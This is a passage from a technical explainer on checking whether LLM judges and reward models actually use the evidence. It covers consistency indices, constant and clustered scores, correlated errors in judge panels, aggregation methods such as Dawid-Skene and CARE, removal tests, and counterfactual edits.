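| Consistency index | Random answers, alternating extremes | The same answer throughout |
| Mahalanobis distance | Random answers, constant extreme answers | Repeated answers near the average |

The consistency index misses straightlining because it can't compute a correlation for answers that never vary.

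To catch up-and-down patterns, Biemann and colleagues propose an index called Laz.R, which measures how well each answer predicts the next:

Laz.R = Σ(*nᵢⱼ*² / *nᵢ*) / (*N* − 1),

where *nᵢⱼ* is the number of times answer *j* directly follows answer *i*, *nᵢ* is the number of times any answer follows *i*, and *N* is the number of answers. It equals 1 for a straightliner. In the example it is 6/9 for the annotator who moves up and down the scale and 5/9 for the one who reads. Ten ratings are too few to separate them, and Biemann and colleagues recommend at least 20. Laz.R can't detect random answers.

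Most of these statistics correlate only weakly with each other, so Curran (2016), in *Methods for the detection of carelessly invalid responses in survey data*, recommends applying several in turn. These statistics can also catch people who pass planted items. When Biemann and colleagues surveyed 465 workers on Mechanical Turk, several workers correctly answered the three items that told them what to mark but otherwise repeated one answer or pattern throughout. As a result, they missed the problem with statements such as "I have never used a computer".

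The annotator who judges by polish passes all of these checks. That person's ratings differ from the careful annotator's only on the polished response with the fatal error, and they vary and are consistent with one another as careful ratings should be. If most annotators judge by polish, Mahalanobis distance can even flag the careful one, whose ratings are then further from the average.

### Constant and clustered scores from model judges

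An LLM judge usually receives each case in a separate request. It can't see its previous verdicts, and its scores simply follow the order in which the developer sent the cases, so runs and up-and-down patterns aren't evidence of inattention. How much the scores vary from case to case is still informative.

In the extreme case, a judge gives every response the same score. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues checked for this while testing an AI coach for dental hygiene students (*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, 2026). Five judges scored 200 responses from each of six versions of the coach on seven criteria. For four versions, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave all 200 responses full marks for following instructions. Granite-4.2-30B did the same for relevance in two versions and for safety in one.

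A constant score can be correct, since all 200 responses may have followed the instructions. Thirty-five faulty responses helped to show whether the judges' scores depended on the text. These responses had run on until they hit the length limit, and nearly all had drifted into repeated, unrelated or invented text. GPT-6.1 Sol gave them an average of 0.71 for following instructions, compared with 0.99 for the other 365 responses from the same two versions of the coach, so its scores do depend on the text. Granite gave the faulty responses 0.98 for relevance and the others 0.99, while the other four judges marked the faulty ones down by about 0.37 or more. Granite therefore seems to give nearly the same relevance score whatever the response says, though the sample is small and nobody knows how far the scores should have fallen.

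Constant scores also inflate agreement. If two judges each give full marks to 95% of responses and the same lower mark to the rest, they will match on 90.5% of all responses even if their choices are unrelated.

Less extreme judges cluster on a few favourite scores. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) measures this with an effective number of scale points,

*D*₂ = 1 / Σ*pₛ*²,

where *pₛ* is the share of verdicts with score *s*. A judge that uses five scores equally often has a *D*₂ of 5, and one that always gives the same score has a *D*₂ of 1. On a scale from 0 to 100, one judge gave 37 different scores, but its *D*₂ was only about 7. Just four scores (85, 75, 45 and 65) made up 70.2% of the verdicts from a DeepSeek model. This isn't proof of inattention, because a teacher who marks in steps of ten may still read every essay. It does mean that a scale with 101 points may distinguish only a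 handful of levels.

Clustering does more harm when good and bad responses get the same score. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges separately scored the two responses in pairs where the better one was already known. The better responses often got more than 8 out of 10, and the worse ones only slightly less. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B scored the better response higher in 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9%. Ties count as failures, so these low figures mostly reflect ties rather than a preference for the worse responses.

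Scores can also bunch towards the middle. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the models scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points above the human mark and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Part of this is a statistical artefact, because the essays with the highest human marks include some that people marked too generously, and any second marker would tend to score those lower. Sunkavalli therefore tested four sets of English essays in which each essay had two independent human marks, using one mark to group the essays and the other for comparison. The bunching remained in two sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the other, so developers need to check for it on their own material.

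A judge that scores several criteria in one request is more like a survey respondent, because it can see the marks it has already given. When Sunkavalli asked six of the cheaper models about each criterion separately, the median correlation between criteria that essay quality didn't explain fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Human markers show this correlation too, and on two sets of English essays, no model showed more of it than the more affected of two trained markers.

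*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) checks consistency by reversing the scale, so that 1 is the best score instead of 5, for example, and then converting the scores back. The converted scores should match the original ones about as closely as two runs on the original scale match each other. A judge that habitually answers 4 fails, because its 4 on the reversed scale converts to a 2.

### High repeat consistency

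A judge that calls every response good would pass a common check, in which developers run a judge several times on the same cases and take matching scores as a good sign. Real judges can also be very repeatable and still inaccurate. In Sunkavalli's study, nine of the 12 models reached the usual standard of repeatability with a single score per essay, and the other three needed two. Yet in three of the four sets of English essays, even the best model was further from the human marks than a second trained person was. Averaging more runs wouldn't close the gap because, in Sunkavalli's words, "replication sharpens a biased estimate".

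A useful check is to compare the variation between repeats with the variation between cases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges score answers to 29 questions 50 times. Differences between questions accounted for 55.3% of the variation in scores, and differences between repeats for the other 44.7%. The first share need not reflect differences in quality, although the paper interprets it that way. A judge that measured only length would give each answer the same score every time, so all of its variation would be between questions.

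*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) similarly reports how much a judge's estimates of quality move when the prompt changes, and how much of the variation in those estimates reflects differences between responses instead of uncertainty. A judge that gives every response the same score does well on the first measure and badly on the second, but one that scores by length can do well on both. To detect a judge that scores by length, the developer has to change the content being judged. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), judges scored 0.945 for stability under edits that shouldn't affect the verdict, but only 0.319 for responsiveness to edits that should.

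### Estimating error rates from agreement

Agreement between different judges looks like better evidence than one judge's agreement with itself. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each rater's error rates from the raters' answers alone, without an answer key. Let π*ₖ* be the share of cases whose true class is *k*, and let θ*ⱼ*(*v* | *k*) be the probability that rater *j* answers *v* when the truth is *k*. The probability of a particular set of answers to one case is then

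*P*(*v*₁, …, *v_J*) = Σ*ₖ* π*ₖ* × θ₁(*v*₁ | *k*) × … × θ*_J*(*v_J* | *k*).

The usual way to fit the model has four steps:

1. Treat the majority answer to each case as the truth.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates by comparing their answers with it.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each possible truth, so that raters with fewer errors count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

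Agreement between raters is a useful sign of accuracy if they agree because they are often right. On yes-or-no questions, two raters who make independent errors agree on 82% of cases if each is right 90% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but on only 58% if each is right 70% of the time.

The formula multiplies the raters' probabilities, which assumes that their errors are independent given the truth. In other words, when one rater misjudges a bad response, the others are no more likely to misjudge it. Judges with a shared prior violate this assumption.

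Suppose half of 100 responses are good and half are bad, and judging by polish alone gives the right verdict for 70% of each group. Three judges do this, so they always agree. Two others read the responses and are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors.

| | Actual accuracy | Accuracy estimated from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge that goes by polish | 70% | 100% |
| Each judge that reads | 90% | 66% |

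The three judges that decide by polish win every majority vote, so the method treats their verdicts as correct and estimates their error rates as zero. The careful judges match those verdicts 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the time. Repeating the steps changes nothing, because judges with no estimated errors outweigh all the others. The final verdicts are 70% accurate, although either careful judge alone would have been 90% accurate.

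The careful judges agree with each other on 82% of cases, while two judges with independent errors and 66% accuracy would agree on only about 55%. The careful judges must therefore be responding to something besides polish, but we can't tell from the votes alone whether it is quality.

### How many independent judges a panel contains

Real panels share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391. A formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

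*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2,

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation.

When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Ambiguous sentences can't fully explain this, because the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges even on sentences where at least 80% of the people agreed. Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a majority vote (72.0%).

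More capable judges make fewer errors but may share more of them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. The models averaged 92% accuracy, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, so the panel of three provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The study doesn't identify the cause. A shared prior would produce this pattern, but so would mistakes in the answer key, because accurate judges would all be marked wrong on the same cases.

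A panel with a higher effective number of judges can be less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the panel's effective number was 3.8, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models above.

### Aggregation that allows for shared influences

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to separate quality from confounders, which are other influences, such as length, that push many judges in the same direction. Their method starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores and splits it into two parts:

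Θ = *S* − *L*.

The matrix *S*, which has few non-zero entries, represents direct links between particular judges. The matrix *L* represents a few hidden factors that each affect many judges. One version of the method, CARE-SVD, treats the strongest factor in *L* as quality and weights the judges by how closely their scores follow it. Another version, CARE-Tensor, uses *S* to sort the judges into three groups whose errors should be unrelated. It then uses how the three groups' scores vary together to estimate quality and a confounder separately.

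Zhao and colleagues tested both versions with panels of 11 to 20 small models. The table shows accuracy on six preference and classification datasets.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU, better response | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
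| PKU, safer response | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summaries | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat the majority vote on all six datasets, while CARE-SVD did worse than the majority vote on three. Dawid and Skene's method did about 15 points worse than the majority vote on both PKU datasets, as one might expect if it gave more weight to judges that shared a bias. CARE-SVD had the lowest error on each of six other datasets with numerical scores. Its error was up to 26.8% lower than the majority vote's, but averaging the scores achieved most of that reduction, and CARE-SVD's error was only 9% lower than the average's.

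CARE-Tensor did especially well on some responses with no content. When the answer was only the words "Thought process:", the panel's majority vote called it correct 67.4% of the time, and CARE-Tensor never did. When the answer was the single word "Solution", the majority vote called it correct 55.8% of the time and CARE-Tensor 37.1%, which is still far too high.

CARE-SVD assumes that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. In the example with five judges, the strongest shared influence was polish, which the method could mistake for quality. When the assumption is doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify which factor represents quality, which again requires some known answers. It's also unclear whether the gains extend to the strongest models. Hossain and colleagues tried other ways of allowing for shared errors, and on eight factuality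 datasets none was more accurate than a majority vote.

Another option is to keep the panel's verdict and estimate the risk that it is wrong. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) calculate a risk score without using correct answers. The score rises when the panel is undecided, when a judge's confidence doesn't fit the other judges' answers and, where the data allow, when swapping the responses or changing the rubric shifts the verdict probabilities. Averaged over five datasets, about 27% of the panels' majority verdicts were wrong. In the half with the lowest risk scores, 14.7% were wrong, compared with 17.4% in the half selected by the best simpler measure of uncertainty. The score also flagged one unanimous but wrong verdict because that verdict was unusually sensitive to swaps or rubric changes. However, if the judges share a firm prior that none of these changes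 affects, the score will stay low even when they are all wrong.

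## Removing the evidence to see whether the verdict changes

A developer can send an LLM judge the same case in two separate requests, once complete and once without some of the evidence, and compare the verdicts. A researcher who does this with a survey respondent can't treat the two answers as independent, because the respondent remembers the first version of the question.

The judge's accuracy without the evidence is its blind baseline. Subtracting it from the judge's ordinary accuracy gives the gain from evidence:

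gain = accuracy with the evidence − accuracy without it.

Suppose a judge checks 200 summaries of company reports, and half the summaries are accurate. It judges 170 correctly when it has the reports and 130 when it doesn't, so its blind baseline is 65% and its gain from the reports is 20 points. Guessing would give 50%, so the summaries must contain some clue to the answer. The baseline can also come from a simple classifier, such as one that predicts verdicts from the rubric alone.

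Researchers first used blind baselines to test datasets. In natural language inference, the task that Kohli gave to nine models, classifiers could often guess how two sentences were related from the second one alone, partly because people often write contradictions with words such as "not" and "nobody". In visual question answering, systems answered many questions correctly without the picture. For example, the answer to a question about a banana's colour is usually "yellow". High scores on these datasets had made the systems look better at reading and seeing than they were.

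### Judges that lose little without the image

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) measured how much judges gain from seeing the image when they compare two answers to a question about it. They call this gain the image reliance score. They used two benchmarks, and first corrected mistakes in the human labels. MLLM-as-a-Judge has 7,756 comparisons, and VL-RewardBench has 1,247, which were chosen because several smaller models had made errors on them.

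| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, without image | With | Gain | VL-RewardBench, without image | With | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.46% | 66.45% | 0.99 | 57.92% | 61.12% | 3.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.94% | 66.92% | 1.98 | 53.71% | 56.25% | 2.54 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 62.46% | 65.28% | 2.82 | 55.44% | 59.46% | 4.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 53.32% | 56.21% | 2.89 | 42.63% | 44.76% | 2.13 |
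| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 59.96% | 58.95% | −1.01 | 46.31% | 48.83% | 2.52 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 65.48% | 65.35% | −0.13 | 54.13% | 56.01% | 1.88 |

Seeing the image raised the judges' scores by less than 3 points on the first benchmark and less than 5 on the second. Two of the six judges did slightly better on the first benchmark without the image. All six are older models.

The judges seem to have relied on how informative each answer was, meaning how much it added to a minimal reply in facts, context or explanation. In one case, the question asked for the name of a park. One answer correctly stated that the picture didn't show the name. The other gave a name and claimed it was written on a bench. The judge chose the second answer, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replied that the name couldn't be determined. Zou and colleagues give several such examples but don't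 report how often this happens.

To measure the preference, they had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. Its choices matched human annotators' choices in 91% of a sample from one benchmark and 94% of a sample from the other. Informativeness bias is the judge's accuracy when the better answer is the more informative one, minus its accuracy when the better answer is the less informative one. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o scored 85.3% when the better answer was more informative and 26.3% when it was less informative, a bias of 59 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 40.6 points.

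Informative answers tend to be longer, but length explains only part of the bias. When the researchers padded the shorter answers with repetition until the two answers were within five words of each other in length, GPT-4o's bias fell to 44.6 points and Gemini's to 33.7.

The benchmark hid the problem because the more informative answer was the worse one in only 32% of pairs. Someone who always chose the more informative answer would have scored about 68%, which is higher than any judge in the table. When Zou and colleagues balanced the two kinds of pair, accuracy fell to around 55%, little better than tossing a coin. (For GPT-4o, the average of 85.3% and 26.3% is 55.8%.)

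### Correcting the answers before comparing them

GPT-4o judged slightly less accurately when it first wrote its own answer to use as a reference, because it began to reject true details that its answer had left out. This is an obvious repair to try when a judge can answer the question correctly.

Zou and colleagues' method, BIRCH, starts from the two candidate answers instead. The judge checks each answer against the image, corrects what is wrong and removes what the image doesn't support. If an answer identifies an aircraft as a Boeing 747 but the image doesn't show the model, the judge changes this to "a commercial airliner". The judge merges the corrected answers into one text and compares the original answers with it. The merged text is about as detailed as the candidates, so it keeps their true details and makes the false ones easier to spot.

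| GPT-4o on MLLM-as-a-Judge | All pairs | Better answer is more informative | Better answer is less informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% |
| Own answer as reference | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% |
| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% |

Across eight judges and both benchmarks, accuracy rose by 2.6 to 9.8 points. The gains were smaller for models with weaker vision, as one would expect if the method depends on the judge correcting the answers properly. The method takes about twice as long, at 7.5 seconds per comparison instead of 3.9 for one judge. It also fixes only part of the problem, since GPT-4o still chose the wrong answer in more than half of the pairs where the informative answer was worse.

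Related evidence from somewhat newer models concerns answering questions, not judging answers. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) paired 499 pictures of unusual scenes with false text describing what one would normally expect. GPT-5.1 answered 7.9% of the questions correctly when it received the picture and text together, and 84.2% when it first described the picture without the text and then considered the text in a second step. Most of the improvement came from working in two steps, since it scored 63.7% when the text was visible in both.

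Looking at the image first doesn't help every judge, however. Kimi-K2.5 did worse when the first step hid the text (58.8%, against 64.0% with the text visible). The size of the problem also depended on which model wrote the false text. On 100 pictures with text by a different model, GPT-5.1 scored 68% without any special procedure. A developer would have to test whether this order helps a particular judge.

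### What the gain leaves out

A gain near zero is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks. Let *b* be the share of cases that the judge gets right only with the evidence, and *c* the share that it gets right only without it. Then

gain = *b* − *c*.

If *b* is 15% and *c* is 14%, the gain is 1 point, although the evidence changed whether the judge was right in 29% of cases.

Something like this probably happened with the images. Zou and colleagues describe their judges as nearly blind, but they also found that informativeness bias was consistently stronger without the image, by as much as 18.6 points, so the images must have changed some verdicts. Suppose the image raises a judge's overall accuracy by 1 point and lowers its bias by 15. On a benchmark with the same 32% share of misleading pairs, its accuracy must have risen by about 11 points on those pairs and fallen by about 4 on the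 rest, which means the judge does use the image, though not very well. A developer should therefore calculate the gain separately for the cases where the evidence ought to matter most, and count changed verdicts as well as comparing accuracy.

One difficulty with counting changed verdicts is that irrelevant material changes them too. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, asked 13 models whether a phrase such as "kicked the bucket" was literal or figurative in a given sentence. The right label depended only on the sentence. Some versions came with an image of the phrase's meaning in that sentence, some with an image of the other meaning, and some with no image. The prompt told the models to ignore any image.

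Adding a matching image changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding a misleading one changed 19.4%. Agreement with the human majority stayed about the same, at 54.4% with no image, 53.7% with a matching one and 54.7% with a misleading one. When the two images led to different labels, only 37% of the differences were in the direction of the meaning shown. Keeping the image but deleting the instruction to ignore it changed 11.6% of the labels. The more recent models changed fewer labels when an image was added, about 10% for GPT-5.2 and about 11% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

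If a judge changes 10% of its verdicts when a developer removes a document, it may not have been using that document. The developer needs a comparison, such as how many verdicts change when they remove an irrelevant document of the same length. Rerunning the judge on the complete case also helps, since some judges' verdicts vary from run to run.

Detecting a small gain also takes many cases. If the evidence changes whether the judge is right in 20% of cases, a gain measured on 1,247 cases has a 95% margin of error of about ±2.5 points. Several of the gains on VL-RewardBench were no larger than that.

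### Newer judges with and without a source text

Judges of text have gained much more from seeing the evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether a source document supported each of 1,100 claims. Opus 4.8 is much newer than GPT-4o, though no longer Anthropic's best model. The models were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims, for which guessing would give 0.5. They scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

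The weakest judge with the document thus did far better than the strongest without it, although the most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. In another of their tests, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replied that its sources didn't contain the answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When given the sources, it found that the reply was false, because one of them gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

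The text and image judges did different tasks, so the contrast between them doesn't establish that models attend to text better than to pictures. The text judge had to decide only whether the document supported each claim, and the claims were balanced between supported and unsupported. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, a preference for detail was enough for a respectable score. The gain also varied across text tasks. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogues, and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the judge couldn't use documents that long.

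Much of the benefit of providing the article came from fewer false alarms. When Gemini 2.5 Flash checked sentences in news summaries without the article, it flagged 93% of the sentences with errors, but also 80% of those without. With the article, false alarms fell to 31%, and the model found slightly fewer of the errors. A developer who measured only the share of errors found would have concluded that the article made the checks worse.

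The opposite mistake is also possible. Kumar and colleagues tested the same judge on answers that a system had written from retrieved passages. They gave the judge either no source, the right source, or the source for a different question.

| What the judge saw with the answer | Errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 60.7% | 12.4 |
| Source for another question | 76.1% | 20.9 |
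| Right source | 92.3% | 7.5 |

The judge found more errors when given the wrong source because it flagged more of everything. Only the right source both raised the share of errors found and reduced false alarms.

These figures depend on how complaints are matched to particular errors, which another model did here. In a larger test of the same kind, with 562 errors, the model's matching showed the judge catching 65% of them without the source and 91% with it. A stricter rule, based on whether the judge had quoted the faulty words, gave 95% and 92%, but without the source the judge quoted so much text that it was bound to include most of the errors. The results for the 1,100 claims don't have this problem, because each verdict was a simple yes or no.

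Removing evidence sometimes improves a judge. On short factual questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a balanced accuracy of 0.645 when given the question and answer without supporting text, and 0.790 when given only the answer. It wrongly flagged 54% of the correct answers when given the question and 20% when not. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to recall its own answer and mark down anything different. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the cause isn't certain, but the explanation fits Lee and colleagues' finding that judges reject responses that conflict with what they believe.

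Extra evidence can also lead a judge to rely less on better evidence. When Kumar and colleagues added a correct, human-written summary to the news article, the judge's balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.618. It began to flag true sentences, apparently because their content wasn't in the reference summary. Adding a reference answer did help on questions with only one right answer.

Developers can run a version of the removal test without knowing the right verdicts. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models grade essays from the Thai bar exam. With all the material, their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.57 without the grading regulations and to 0.47 without the model answer. GPT-5.4 Pro's average score changed by 0.87 without the regulations. The marks depended on these documents, which were one reason the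 models agreed. But even without the model answer, the models agreed more than the human examiners did with it (0.36). The remaining agreement could come from the essays, legal knowledge the models share, or shared marking habits, and the test can't separate these.

### Reward models without the question

A reward model receives a prompt and a response, so the developer can remove the prompt. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, using reward models that estimate whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. Another model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. If the reward model judges well, its picks should be correct more often than a single solution. The researchers repeated the selection without the question and with the question from a different problem.

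| Reward model | Solutions to choose from | No selection | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scores the final outcome | 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scores each step | 8 | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

(The figures are averages over four sets of problems. A different model wrote the solutions for the Skywork model, which is why its row starts so much higher.)

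With the Skywork model, removing the question lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. Selection had added only 2.1 points to begin with, so the small drop is weak evidence that the model ignores the question. The Llama results are clearer. The first Llama model improved accuracy by 10.4 points with the right question, by 7.4 with no question, and not at all with the wrong one.

Removing the question also changed the ranking of solutions less than swapping the question or removing the first half of the solution did. But replacing the question's numbers with random ones changed the Skywork model's scores a great deal, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. These are small models from 2024, and the result may not hold for current ones.

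The results are consistent with each other if the solution usually restates the question, because a reward model can then use the question when it is present and still judge most solutions without it. Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens, and the question is how many pens it has. A typical solution reads "There are 12 boxes of 8 pens, so there are 12 × 8 = 96 pens." Without the question, the model can still work out most of it from the solution and check the multiplication. If the model instead sees a question with 15 boxes, the solution contradicts it and the score should drop.

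Kumar and colleagues' judge kept 98% of its ability to find errors when it had only the most relevant 11% of the source. A developer who removed the other 89% and saw little change shouldn't conclude that the judge ignores sources.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess whether a solution is consistent, not whether it solves the problem. The evidence supports only part of this. Checking that a solution is consistent with the question is part of a judge's job. The worry is justified for solutions that misread the question and then reason correctly from the misreading. Without the question, a reward model has no way to detect a misreading in "There are 15 boxes of 8 pens, so there are 120 pens." If most of the wrong solutions in a test contain bad arithmetic and few misread the question, removing the question will change few verdicts, even if the reward model relies heavily on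 the question to catch misreadings.

A removal test can miss attention when the evidence is redundant, and it can suggest attention where there is none because of the instability that Omar and colleagues found. Testing the judge with the right evidence, no evidence and the wrong evidence is more informative than testing it with only two of these. If all three give the same verdicts, the judge probably isn't using the evidence. If only the wrong evidence changes them, the rest of the case probably contains what the judge needs.

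For reward models, a change in score isn't enough either. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out that one can add any function of the prompt, *c*(*x*), to a reward,

*r*′(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) + *c*(*x*),

without changing which response to that prompt wins. A reward model might lower all its scores when a question looks odd and still rank the responses exactly as before. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of altered numbers by how much individual scores changed, so that result could include such a shift. Their selection test doesn't have this weakness, because it depends only on which solution scored highest.

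The prompt-only part does matter when developers compare responses to different prompts, such as when they pick the best 30% of a dataset for training. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt. The rankings within each prompt stayed the same, but the selected responses were less helpful with all six of the main reward models they tested, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With two more recent judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, helpfulness fell by 0.10 and 0.22 points. Developers should therefore test dependence on the prompt in the way they will use the scores.

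### Separating the part of a reward that ignores the prompt

Removing the prompt altogether gives a reward model an input unlike anything in its training, a problem that swapping in other prompts avoids. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model that did well on standard benchmarks. They measured the difference between its scores for the preferred and the rejected response in each training pair, then measured it again with prompts from other pairs. On average, the difference stayed close to its original value, so much of the model's preference didn't depend on what the user had asked.

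A reward model can learn to ignore the prompt because each pair of responses usually appears with only one prompt in training. The model can fit the label by learning that one response is better in general, and nothing in the data contradicts that.

To measure the problem, Mao and colleagues split the reward into a prompt-related part and a prompt-free part:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*₁(*x*, *y*) + *r*₂(*y*).

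Only differences between responses affect which one wins, so they work with the gap between two responses, written Δ. The prompt-free gap Δ*r*₂ is the number that satisfies

average over prompts *x* of σ(Δ*r*(*x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) − Δ*r*₂(*y*₁, *y*₂)) = ½,

where σ again converts a gap in scores into a probability of winning. In other words, once one subtracts the prompt-free gap, neither response is favoured on average across prompts. Whatever preference remains must come from the particular prompt.

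Suppose the first response beats the second by 3 points under its real prompt, and by 2 points and 1 point under two other prompts, with all three prompts weighted equally. The prompt-free gap is 2, because subtracting 2 from each gap leaves 1, 0 and −1, and the corresponding probabilities that the first response wins average one half. The prompt therefore accounts for only 1 of the original 3 points. If the gaps were 3, 0 and −3, the prompt-free gap would be zero and the whole preference would depend on the prompt.

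In general there is no shortcut like this, but the calculation is easy and needs no second model. The average falls steadily as Δ*r*₂ rises, so a computer can try a value, then try a higher one if the average is above one half or a lower one if it is below, halving the range each time. A plain average of the rewards would be simpler, but a huge score under one rare prompt could then outweigh the preference under all the others.

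Mao and colleagues used the prompt-free gap to choose training data. At each step, they trained on pairs with a small or negative gap and returned the others to the data for later use. When the gap is large, the model already prefers the right response regardless of the prompt, so training on that pair tends to strengthen a preference that ignores the prompt. In one test, the preferred response was the longer one in 80% of training pairs. Ordinary training quickly produced a preference for length, and average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was 50.6%, compared with 55.8% when training used the selected data.

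On ordinary training data, the method raised RewardBench accuracy from 72% to 82% for a model based on Llama 3 8B and from 66% to 75% for one based on Mistral 7B. RRM, an earlier method for the same problem, reached 77% and 70%. The reward models also selected better answers. When the Llama-based model chose the best of 32 answers, its choices won 44.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that corrects for length, up from 35.8% with ordinary training. All of these models are older and fairly small.

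The two parts of the split may not simply add up, which would make the numbers only approximate. For this reason, Mao and colleagues don't use the prompt-related part as a score. The prompt-free gap also depends on the choice of prompts. For ordinary datasets, they give the real prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among prompts drawn from other examples. Most of those prompts will have nothing to do with either response, so the gap partly measures which of two irrelevant answers the model scores higher.

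A response can also relate to its prompt without answering it well. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) trains a "prompt decoder" to measure how closely a response relates to its prompt. The decoder did little better than chance at distinguishing preferred responses from rejected ones, presumably because both are usually on topic.

The prompt-free part should not always be zero. A response full of insults or invented quotations is worse than an honest one for almost any question, so a good reward model will score the honest one higher largely regardless of the prompt. A large prompt-free gap is a problem when the better response depends on the prompt. For example, one user may want a single sentence and another a full explanation, but the reward model scores the same long answer higher for both.

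## Changing the evidence to see whether the verdict follows

When a developer removes evidence from a case, the right verdict is often unclear. A counterfactual edit avoids this problem by keeping the case complete but changing the evidence so that the right verdict reverses. The developer then checks whether the judge's verdict reverses too.

### How to make a counterfactual edit

In the company report example, where the judge has called the summary accurate because both texts state that profits fell, the developer takes five steps:

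1. Find the fact that decides the verdict, which here is the direction of profits.
2. Reverse that fact everywhere it appears in the report, including the tables and the chairman's letter.
3. Leave everything else alone, including the summary and the judge's instructions.
4. Make a control edit to another copy of the report, changing something that doesn't matter, such as the postal address.
5. Send the judge all three versions in separate requests and compare the verdicts.

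The flip rate is the share of reversals after which the verdict changes as it should. Some verdicts change after any alteration at all, so the developer subtracts the rate for the control:

net flip rate = flip rate after reversals − flip rate after control edits.

If a judge changes 120 of 200 verdicts after the reversals and 20 of 200 after the control edits, its net flip rate is 60% − 10% = 50 percentage points. A judge that never changes its verdict scores zero, and so does one that changes 30% of its verdicts after either kind of edit.

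The second step can involve a lot of rewriting. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had language models edit the source passages for 300 questions. For a question about how Caitlin Clark's first professional basketball season affected attendance, a model only had to change a 48% increase to 35%. For a question about a trial over the heartburn drug Zantac, a model changed a verdict for the defence into one for the plaintiff, and also had to make the company's share price fall instead of rise. Selvam and Ghosh checked that each edit was of the intended type, changed the answer to the question, left the passages consistent with one another, removed all traces of the original answer and contradicted the original. Of the 300 edits, 275 passed all five checks.

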